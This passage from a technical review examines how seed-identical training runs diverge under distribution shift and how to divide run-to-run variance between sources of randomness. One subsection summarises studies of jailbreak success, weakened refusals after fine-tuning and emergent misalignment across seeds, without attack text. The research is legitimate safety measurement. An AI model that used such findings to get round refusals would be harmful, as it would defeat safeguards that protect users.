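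| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 |

The spread on sketches is more than seven times that on the validation set. The gap between the validation set and ImageNet-V2 may be chance. ImageNet-V2 is a fifth the size of the validation set, so its scores are noisier. By a rough calculation, the true spread could be anywhere from zero to 0.05 points on the validation set and from zero to 0.1 on ImageNet-V2. The spreads on the other three test sets exceed the validation set's by too much to explain this way.

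The real variation between runs is still small in absolute terms. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on sketches by just over 1 point on average. A researcher comparing two methods by their average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch would often need only one run of each if the expected difference were 3 points. One run of each would be too risky for the speech-recognition model of Ginjala and colleagues, whose runs differed much more on new recordings. They checked that difference separately against evaluation noise. Jordan's experiment shows that shift can create real differences between runs, but its numbers don't apply to other models and tasks.

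Runs that scored higher than others under one shift tended not to have the same advantage under another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, whose scores were somewhat related (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain many sketch-like images. For every other pair of test sets, including each shifted set paired with the validation set, one score explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. Choosing the run with the best validation score would therefore have barely helped in finding one that did well on ImageNet-Sketch.

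### Why shift separates the runs

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation based on logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that if the training inputs don't vary in some direction, training never changes the weights in that direction:

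final weights = part fixed by the training data + untouched part of the starting weights

Suppose one feature measures darkness and equals zero in every training photograph. Training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the darkness weight keeps its random starting value, perhaps 0.3 in one run and −0.4 in another. The two models behave identically on daytime photographs. On a night photograph with a darkness of 5, this weight adds 1.5 to the first model's total and subtracts 2 from the second's. Within each model, the weight shifts the total for every night photograph in the same direction, so the model's errors on those photographs are correlated. Jordan's correction measures the resulting covariance.

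On this account, runs should diverge when a shift introduces something new, such as night scenes or sketches, but not when it only changes how often familiar inputs occur. Jordan regards the contrast between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 as evidence that this explanation also applies to neural networks. The evidence is incomplete because ImageNet-V2 was meant to involve no shift. A better test would include a shift that reverses a familiar pattern without adding any new kind of image, for instance by showing animals usually seen indoors in outdoor settings.

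The starting weights are also unlikely to be the only source of differences between runs. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 runs per setting, Jordan varied only the starting weights, only the data order or only the data augmentation. After 64 epochs, varying any one of them changed test scores about as much as varying all three together. The experiment tested models on images like those used in training, so it does not show which source matters most under shift.

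Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for very wide networks while holding the starting weights fixed. In their analysis, the variance of predictions between runs grows as test inputs get farther from the training inputs, because the training data constrain distant predictions less. According to *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022), features from runs with different seeds carry roughly the same information about the training distribution, but possibly very different information about a new one.

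Predictions can vary more between runs without accuracy varying more, because two runs that make different mistakes but equally many get the same score. The spread in accuracy between runs grows only when many of a run's errors rise or fall together, as in the darkness example. Ramé and colleagues also show that when the relation between inputs and answers changes, the main problem is an error that the runs share. For example, if digit color predicts the label in training and the relation reverses in testing, all runs can fail in the same way and may get similar scores.

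Difficulty could also explain part of the excess, since runs can differ more on a hard test than on one that nearly all of them pass. Jordan's correction removes the extra test-set noise of a harder test, but it doesn't separate the spread caused by difficulty from the spread caused by unfamiliar inputs. Ginjala and colleagues compared easy and hard recordings of the familiar kind with recordings from a new collection. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on the easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on the hard ones and 18.6% on the new collection. They attribute part of the increase to difficulty and most of it to the shift.

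## How much equally accurate runs differ under shift

Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs differed by only a fraction of a point even on sketches, while the speech models of Ginjala and colleagues differed by more than 8 points on new recordings. Other measurements vary even more widely, from shifted tests where runs stay as close together as on familiar data to tests where one run gets almost everything wrong and another gets most examples right.

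### Damaged photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of Jordan's classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much bigger model that Google had pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. They tested all 80 models on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which adds simulated damage such as blur or pixelation to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest level of damage.

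| Test set | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on clean ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 runs will be about 11 points apart, while the average run scores only 20%. Chance errors on individual test images can't explain this spread, because independent errors on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. For brightness, they could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22 points, so much of the observed 0.3 could be noise.

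Runs of the bigger model, BiT, differed a third as much as ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. The BiT runs also differed in more than the seed, because D'Amour and colleagues drew the new starting weights in three different ways, with ten runs for each.

Validation accuracy predicted accuracy on damaged images poorly. No correlation between the two was distinguishable from zero, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a modest one. On ObjectNet, however, BiT runs with higher validation accuracy also tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71).

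### Shortcuts in language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported much larger differences in a language task in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

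McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. This usually works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors on each example would produce a standard deviation that large only if the test had about five examples, and HANS has far more.

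No run scored above 4% on passive sentences. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but nearly all 100 models answered that it does. Every run had this fault, so one run would have been enough to discover it. For swapped subjects and objects, a researcher with a single run could have concluded either that BERT always uses the shortcut or that it usually avoids it.

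Averages over several kinds of sentences can hide such differences. McCoy and colleagues describe five of the six main categories in HANS as reasonably consistent between runs. In one of these five, scores ranged from 3% to 24% across the whole category but from 14% to 70% on one of its subcategories.

D'Amour and colleagues also used HANS, as one of twelve stress tests on 100 BERT models from five pretraining runs. The models' MNLI accuracies were again within about a point of each other, but their HANS scores varied widely and were almost unrelated to MNLI accuracy (rank correlation 0.07). On sentences with spelling errors the correlation was about 0.4, so models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to score somewhat higher there.

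They also used BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5% across runs. For the stress test, they took sentences that mention a profession and another person, and changed the pronoun's gender. They measured how much this changed the probability the model assigned to the profession, and compared the change with the real share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across runs. An earlier comparison of different types of pronoun-resolution systems had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of system. The most accurate runs did not show noticeably stronger stereotypes, which suggests that a model can do the task well without them.

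The pretrained models differed even before fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the five models' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten classifiers of skin conditions, which differed more from one another on some skin types than they did overall. Only one skin type showed extra variation that was hard to attribute to a small number of images (p = 0.03).

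### Tissue images from a new hospital

The Camelyon17 dataset in *WILDS* contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors. Models train on images from three hospitals. Researchers use the fourth to decide when to stop training and the fifth, whose images look the most different, for the final test. Over ten seeds, the standard model's accuracy averaged 93.2% at the training hospitals (standard deviation 5.2 points) and 70.3% at the fifth (standard deviation 6.4 points).

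For this reason, the WILDS benchmark specifies ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on most other datasets. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about ±16 points with three runs and ±4.6 with ten.

The runs on this dataset were not equally accurate on familiar data, although researchers often cite it as an example of underspecification. The spread at the training hospitals was 5.2 points, compared with 0.1 points for the ImageNet models. Part of that spread may come from stopping each run when it did best at the fourth hospital, regardless of its accuracy at the other three. The spread at the fourth hospital was only 3.1 points, which the WILDS paper partly attributes to this stopping rule.

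*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) provides a cleaner comparison. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. These models differed in architecture as well as seed, and the variation remained after averaging ten runs of each, so seed alone can't explain it. The paper considers whether near-duplicate images add to the variation. The 85,054 test images come from only ten slides, and images from the same slide resemble each other, so a model that misreads the staining of one slide can misclassify thousands of images. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, adding near-duplicates to the test set increased the variation much more than adding them to the training set.

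The differences between models are therefore real for these ten slides, but less certain for the hospital's other patients. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) found a correlation of 99.87% between models' accuracy on the test images and on a held-out 1% of them. That rules out luck with individual images, but if both sets contain images from the same slides, the differences could still depend on which slides were chosen.

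Accuracy still dropped at new hospitals in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), where a Camelyon17 model scored 96.6% on familiar hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two others. This was a single run, so the spread can't be estimated from it. Training on some data from the new hospital doesn't necessarily remove the spread. When the WILDS researchers added one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data, average accuracy on its remaining slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

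On other WILDS datasets, the effect varied widely by task. For a classifier of toxic comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for overall accuracy and 3.6 for the group of comments with the lowest accuracy. For a model that completes computer code, the standard deviation fell from 0.4 points on familiar projects to 0.1 on new ones. Most of these figures are rough because they come from as few as three runs. The WILDS paper suggests that runs stayed close together on most datasets because the training data came from many sources and models were selected on shifted validation data.

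### Speech recognition on new recordings

Ginjala and colleagues recently measured runs that really did perform alike on familiar data. They took Granite-Speech-2B, IBM's pretrained speech-recognition model, and trained parts of it further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All runs began with identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and the dropout. The six runs differed by 8.57 points on new recordings from Common Voice, a collection made by volunteers. A statistical test for outliers did not identify any run as a failure.

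Their main subject was fairness between groups of speakers. To compare the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, they varied how strongly the model compresses audio before passing it to its language model. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three compression levels and three seeds. For each model, they computed an error gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate.

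In such a 3×3 design, averaging each seed's results over the three compression levels shows that seed's effect, and averaging each compression level's results over the three seeds shows that level's effect. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap and compression for 8.3%, and the two together left 6.4% unexplained. A seed that produced a large gap at one compression level therefore tended to do so at the others, perhaps because it fixed the same data order each time.

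To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Ginjala and colleagues shuffled the seed labels within each compression level and reported p = 0.009. But if the shuffling involves only these nine models, there are only 36 distinct arrangements, so p can't be lower than 1/36, or 0.028, which would still be below the usual 5% threshold. They had decided in advance to keep ethnicity as their main measure only if the seed had a clearly larger effect on it than compression, so the ethnicity result is not typical of all measures. For the gap between age groups, compression accounted for 90.8% of the variation and the seed for 4.9%. For gender, the figures were 87.5% and 9.4%.

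A larger test set left the spread between seeds nearly unchanged. Ginjala and colleagues measured the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among accent groups. They increased the number of recordings with labeled accents from 2,333 to 8,998, which made the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings nine times smaller. The ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, so most of the spread came from real differences between the models. But the ratio closely followed the overall error rate (a correlation of 0.94), so it provides little separate evidence about fairness.

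Three seeds of the 8-billion-parameter version differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually cover a narrower range than six, but even allowing for that, the spread on Common Voice was about half that of the smaller model. Three runs are too few to show that model size was the reason.

More training data weakened the seed's effect in one comparison and strengthened it in another. The seed produced more variation than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures at 460 hours, but on only 6 at 960 hours, where the recordings were also more varied. Going from 100 to 460 hours, however, increased the standard deviation across seeds by 37%. Training for three passes through the data instead of one increased it by 20% on the main measure. The amount of data alone doesn't explain these results, and the added variety may matter more.

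### Robustness to tiny changes

The most extreme figures come from a stress test with no natural shift, which measured the certified robustness of ten digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained. Certified robustness is provable resistance to tiny changes to each pixel, including changes chosen to mislead the model. Its standard deviation across the classifiers reached 28.9 points, and the best and worst classifiers were 83 points apart. These figures don't predict how much the classifiers would differ on another person's handwriting or a new scanner.

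The spread also depends on how large a change the proof allows for. At a limit of 0.006 in scaled pixel values, average certified robustness was 81.6% with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. At 0.007 the average was 54.3% and the standard deviation was 28.9 points, and at 0.008 they were 22.3% and 20.5 points. Runs have the most room to differ when the average is near 50%, so the same ten models can look more or less alike depending on which limit a researcher tests.

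For the models that recognize frost on Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points in accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points in certified robustness. Le and Cao used only 100 images, so independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. The smaller values are weak evidence of real differences, but 11.8 and 28.9 are far too large for independent errors to explain. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in those papers was 9.85 points.

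### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and users try to get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise such a request. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. Each pretrained model was the starting point for two separate safety-training runs that differed only in seed. They collected 20 answers from each final model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

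The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 datasets, and the 95% interval for the dataset's share is 12% to 70%. A single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 points from its dataset's average. The dataset averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing two datasets with one model each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. These points are based on the judge's labels, which overstate failures. The average failure rate was 52.8% by those labels and 27.8% after a check against human labels.

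Runs differed more in which prompts they failed on. Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of pairs of models prompt by prompt, after correcting for the limited number of answers. The average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run. It was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. A list of jailbreaks that work on one model is therefore a poor guide to what would work on the next version, even if the developer retrains on the same data and the overall failure rate stays the same.

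Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, by an amount that depends on the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on each of two general-purpose datasets, with five seeds per combination, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In all four combinations, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more requests than the originals, so a single run would have revealed the problem. The size of the increase was less certain, because the share of requests fulfilled varied across seeds. The widest gap among many comparisons was from 73% to 82%, and some of it may come from randomness in the answers.

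*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse selectively, with two seeds per method, and found differences of a similar size. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would have overestimated the method's stability.

Some behaviors hardly change between runs, even when accuracy does. The three Greek models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 points, but all wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek and at a similar length, between 132 and 152 words on average. This was not a test under shift.

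There is less evidence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning, rather than the seed. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other yet behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference shrank as they used more questions and answers, which suggests that much of it was evaluation noise. In their experiment, harmful behavior mostly followed the training loss, a measure of how well the model fits its training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Neither result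 shows how much runs vary when only the seed changes.

Larger models may be more consistent across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged. Later in training, the larger models converged again, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement was least reliable on rare words. If this also holds for unusual inputs in general, tests on ordinary text will overstate how consistent large models are on those inputs.

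### Spread on familiar and shifted data

The measurements below pair a score on familiar data with a shift metric for the same runs. Figures are in percentage points. "SD" is the standard deviation between runs, and "range" is the difference between the best and worst run.

| Measurement | Runs | What varied | Familiar data | Shifted data or stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues: ResNet-50, pixelation | 50 | seed of full training | SD 0.1 | SD 2.4 |
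| Same models, brightness | 50 | seed of full training | SD 0.1 | SD 0.3 |
| McCoy and colleagues: BERT, subject and object swapped | 100 | data order and classifier weights | range 1.2 | range 66 |
| Same models, passive sentences | 100 | data order and classifier weights | range 1.2 | range 4 |
| *WILDS*: tissue images, fifth hospital | 10 | seed of full training | SD 5.2 | SD 6.4 |
| *WILDS*: code completion, new projects | 3 or more | seed | SD 0.4 | SD 0.1 |
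| Ginjala and colleagues: 2B speech model, Common Voice | 6 | data order and dropout | range 0.04 | range 8.57 |
| Same method, 8B model | 3 | data order and dropout | range 0.06 | range 2.66 |
| Le and Cao: digits, certified robustness | 10 | seed of full training | SD 0.06 | SD up to 28.9 |
| Same method, frost on Mars | 10 | seed of full training | SD 0.2 | SD 4.9 to 11.8 |

The spread on familiar data does not predict the spread under shift. Among procedures with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points or less on familiar data, the standard deviation under shift ranges from 0.3 to 28.9 points. The tissue classifiers varied most on familiar data, yet their spread grew by only a quarter at the new hospital. The spread also varies between tests of the same models. The 50 ResNet-50 runs differed eight times as much on pixelated images as on brightened ones.

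An engineer also can't predict the spread under shift by multiplying the familiar spread by a typical factor. The ratios in the table range from about a quarter to about 500, and striking cases are probably overrepresented because researchers have more reason to publish them. To find out how much runs will differ on night photographs, an engineer has to test several runs on them.

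## Which sources of randomness to vary

An engineer who trains several runs has to decide what should differ between them. McCoy and colleagues varied the data order and the initial weights of a small classifier, while Chang and colleagues also repeated the pretraining and changed its data. This choice determines which differences the runs can reveal and affects how precisely they estimate the procedure's average, because the effect of a source of randomness that all the runs share doesn't average out.

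### What a seed covers

| Source | Does the seed usually cover it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | yes |
| Data order | usually |
| Data augmentation | usually |
| Dropout | usually |
| Training sample (which examples the training set contains) | no |
| Hyperparameter search (the choice of settings such as the learning rate) | no |
| Hardware effects | no |

Changing the seed does not always vary every source of randomness. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images, with three seeds per method. The seed set the initial weights and the dropout, but the code that shuffles the data didn't use it, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. Passing the seed to that code, a one-line change, would have varied the order too.

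"Data order" has several meanings. Some programs reshuffle the examples for every pass through the data, but Kim and colleagues shuffled once and reused that order in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Van der Wal and colleagues used software that shuffles whole documents and then packs them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Researchers also differ in how they measure the result of each run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise and data-order noise separately, and in both cases averages each model's scores over its last few checkpoints before comparing runs. This smooths out fluctuations from late in training, which would still affect a model if only its final checkpoint were deployed.

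Engineers often choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by training with many combinations and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. A second search might end with different settings. If a company will repeat the search every time it retrains, the search and its randomness are part of the training procedure.

### Dividing the variance between sources

The simplest way to study a source of randomness is to vary it alone. A *crossed design* instead varies two sources and trains a model for every combination of their values. The table shows invented accuracies (in percent) under distribution shift for nine runs.

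| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 76 | 68 | 66 | 70 |
| Initialization B | 66 | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Initialization C | 62 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Mean | 68 | 66 | 64 | 66 |

A *main effect* is how far a row or column mean lies from the overall mean. Initialization A has a main effect of +4 and order 1 has one of +2. If the effects added up, the two together would score 66 + 4 + 2 = 72. They scored 76, which leaves 4 points unexplained.

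Each source's share of the variance is the sum of its squared effects over all nine runs, divided by the total for all sources. Initialization contributes 3 × (4² + 0² + 4²) = 96 and data order contributes 3 × (2² + 0² + 2²) = 24. The unexplained part is 4 points in three runs and −2 in the other six, which contributes 72. Out of a total of 192, initialization accounts for 50%, data order for 12.5% and the unexplained part for 37.5%.

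These raw shares overstate the main effects. If the nine results were random numbers, the rows and columns would still account for 25% of the variation each, on average, and the remainder for 50%, because the three parts have 2, 2 and 4 degrees of freedom (the number of values that can vary independently). Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives 48 for initialization, 12 for data order and 18 for the remainder. The 48 contains the remainder's variance plus three times the variance of the true initialization effects, which is therefore (48 − 18)/3 = 10. The same calculation for data order gives −2, which is treated as zero. The corrected shares are 36% for initialization, zero for order and 64% for the remainder. Even the initialization effect is uncertain, since a ratio as large as 48 to 18 would occur by chance in 18% of such experiments. The largest shares in Ginjala and colleagues'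 3×3 design are well above this chance level, but a moderate share from nine runs is little evidence of a real effect.

The remainder combines interaction and error. An *interaction* means that the effect of an initialization depends on the data order, so A and order 1 might work unusually well together. *Error* is everything else that changed, including hardware effects and test-set noise. We can't separate the two with only one run per cell. If we trained A with order 1 again, a second score near 76 would suggest an interaction, and one near 72 would suggest error. With two runs in every cell, half the average squared difference within pairs estimates the error variance. If the pairs typically differed by 2 points, the error variance would be 2, leaving 16 of the remainder's 18 for the interaction.

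The table also shows the weakness of varying one source at a time. The three initializations have a standard deviation of 7.2 points with order 1 but only 2.0 with order 3. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* presents its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full spread, but this holds only on average over data orders, because a single order can exaggerate the spread.

Fine-tuning experiments need a *nested design*, because each fine-tuning run starts from one pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small language model 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines that join cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution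 test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining run accounted for 89.9% of the variance, but they had picked the seven to cover the range from bad to excellent, which inflates that share. For 43 models chosen at random, with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. These shares also don't show how much the effect of the fine-tuning seed differed between models. Among the seven, it changed the accuracy of one middling model by 21 points, but that of the two weakest by only 3 and 5.

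In a nested design, precision depends mostly on the number of runs at the top level. With p pretraining runs and f fine-tuning runs from each,

variance of the average = σ_P²/p + σ_F²/(p·f)

For the 43 random models, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretraining runs (σ_P) and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs (σ_F). Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would give a standard error of 3.7 points, while ten pretrained models, each fine-tuned once, would give 1.3 points.

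### Resampling the data

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of randomness on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source within training, they trained 200 models that differed only in that source. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order.

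Bouthillier and colleagues bootstrapped their data, drawing each training set at random, with repeats, and testing on the examples left out of it. Each model therefore got a new test set as well as new training data. On the three classification tasks, the standard deviations were close to what the binomial formula predicts from the random choice of test examples, and they attribute the variance from data sampling largely to the limited size of the test sets. Their result is strong evidence that small test sets are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a new training sample changes a model more than a new seed does.

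*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) isolates the training sample better. For language models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, it changed the random selection of training text but not the benchmark. Changing the selection produced a standard deviation of at most 0.56 points, about the same as changing the training seed. Three seeds of each kind are too few to rank the two sources. On one dataset, selection produced a smaller standard deviation than the training seed for the smaller model (0.26 versus 0.41 points) but a larger one for the larger model (0.45 versus 0.09).

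### What happens when runs share a source

Holding a source fixed might seem to make an average more precise, since less varies. Bouthillier and colleagues show that it does the opposite. Suppose each of k runs has variance V and every pair of runs has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances of V each and k(k − 1) covariances of ρV each. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρV

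As k grows, V/k vanishes, but the other term approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.3:

| Runs | Variance of the average | Equally precise number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44V | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.37V | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.307V | 3.3 |

Even a million correlated runs could not match four independent ones, because the limit is 1/ρ, or 3.3.

The correlation comes from the main effect of the shared source. If all runs start from initialization A, they all gain the same 4 points, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove that gain. ρ is the share of the total variance due to the fixed source's main effect. In the invented table, ρ would be 0.36 for a fixed initialization and about zero for a fixed data order.

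A source of randomness that all runs share, such as an unusually easy test set, doesn't add to the differences between them, so the variance the researcher observes is on average only (1 − ρ)V. Suppose the full standard deviation, √V, is 9 points, ρ is 0.3 and the researcher trains ten runs. The usual formula would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the true standard error is about 5.5.

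On their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared fully independent runs, each with its own hyperparameter search, with designs that needed less compute because every run reused one search. When only the initial weights changed between runs, a large number of runs was no more precise than two independent ones. Changing only the data split raised this limit to between 2 and 10 independent runs, depending on the task. Changing everything except the search raised it to between 2 and 100.

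Fully independent runs take a lot of compute because each one repeats the search. If each search takes 100 trials, 100 independent runs require 10,000 trainings, while reusing one search requires 200. In the experiments, 100 fully independent measurements took 1,070 hours, while 100 measurements that shared a search but varied everything else took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction. Sharing a search this way takes no more compute than the common practice of changing only the initial weights. On the least favorable task, however, reusing the search limited the average to the precision of about two independent runs.

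### The dispute over the dominant source

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times. They crossed 25 initializations of the final layer with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 with 15 on a larger one. They concluded that initialization and data order matter about equally.

Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that every source of randomness they tried had nearly the same effect. They trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when they varied only the initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware effects, but only 0.26 when they varied all of them together. Changing a single bit of one initial weight produced a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

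Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when they varied both initial weights and data order, 0.0076 when they varied only initial weights, and 0.0072 when they varied only data order.

Squaring these figures shows how much of the full variance each source produces on its own:

| Study | Only initial weights vary | Only data order varies |
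|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, detecting paraphrases | 94% | 90% |
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 78% | 92% |
| Kim and colleagues, language-model loss | 86% | 77% |

Each row adds up to far more than 100% because both percentages include the remainder (interaction and error). The variance from changing only the initial weights is their main effect plus the remainder, and the variance from changing only the data order is the order's main effect plus the same remainder. For Dodge and colleagues, the remainder is therefore about 94 + 90 − 100 = 84% of the variance, which leaves main effects of about 10% for initial weights and 6% for data order. For Kim and colleagues, the same calculation gives a remainder of 63% and main effects of 23% for initial weights and 14% for data order, but these numbers are very rough because there were only five models per condition.

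Summers and Dinneen attribute the overlap to instability in training, which amplifies small differences. In one pair of networks that began one bit apart, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.18 points after the first epoch to 10.4 after the third. Any source of randomness that changes the weights can trigger this amplification, so each source alone produces nearly the full spread, and fixing one removes very little of it. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered no predictions.

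The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because two networks typically disagreed on 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, and luck on those images alone could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.23 points. The disagreement rate is better evidence, because it was about as high after a one-bit change (10.6%) as after varying everything.

Instability also changes how to interpret an interaction between initialization and data order. On fully deterministic hardware, repeating a cell of a crossed design gives exactly the same score, so any variation left after the main effects counts as pure interaction. But if flipping one bit would change the score, that interaction doesn't reflect a stable relationship between the initialization and the data order, and it can be treated as error for planning purposes.

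The main effects in Dodge and colleagues' data are small but probably real. Their test of the best seed against the worst exaggerates the evidence because they chose both seeds after seeing the scores. One initialization's rankings across the datasets are more convincing, since it came first on two, second on another and third on the last.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the balance between sources in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict from census data whether a person earns a high income, and scored fairness as the difference in error rates between women and men. Across 50 runs, changing only the data order produced as much spread in this score as changing both the order and the initial weights, while changing only the initial weights produced far less.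 From epoch to epoch, the scores of two runs with the same data order but different initial weights had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same initial weights but different data orders.

Ganesh and colleagues traced the variation in fairness scores to the most recent training examples. Women with high incomes were rare in the data, and the network's predictions for them kept changing late in training. When 1,000 saved models with different training histories were trained further on the same sequence of batches, their fairness scores converged within about one epoch. Here the data order has a large main effect, and averaging 50 runs that share an order would be little better than training one.

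The two findings are compatible because they concern different scores. Accuracy on a large test set barely depends on which examples came last, but the error rate for a small group can depend on it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looked at which kinds of text contribute most to a language model's training. The patterns were similar across seeds, and perhaps slightly more sensitive to data order than to initial weights.

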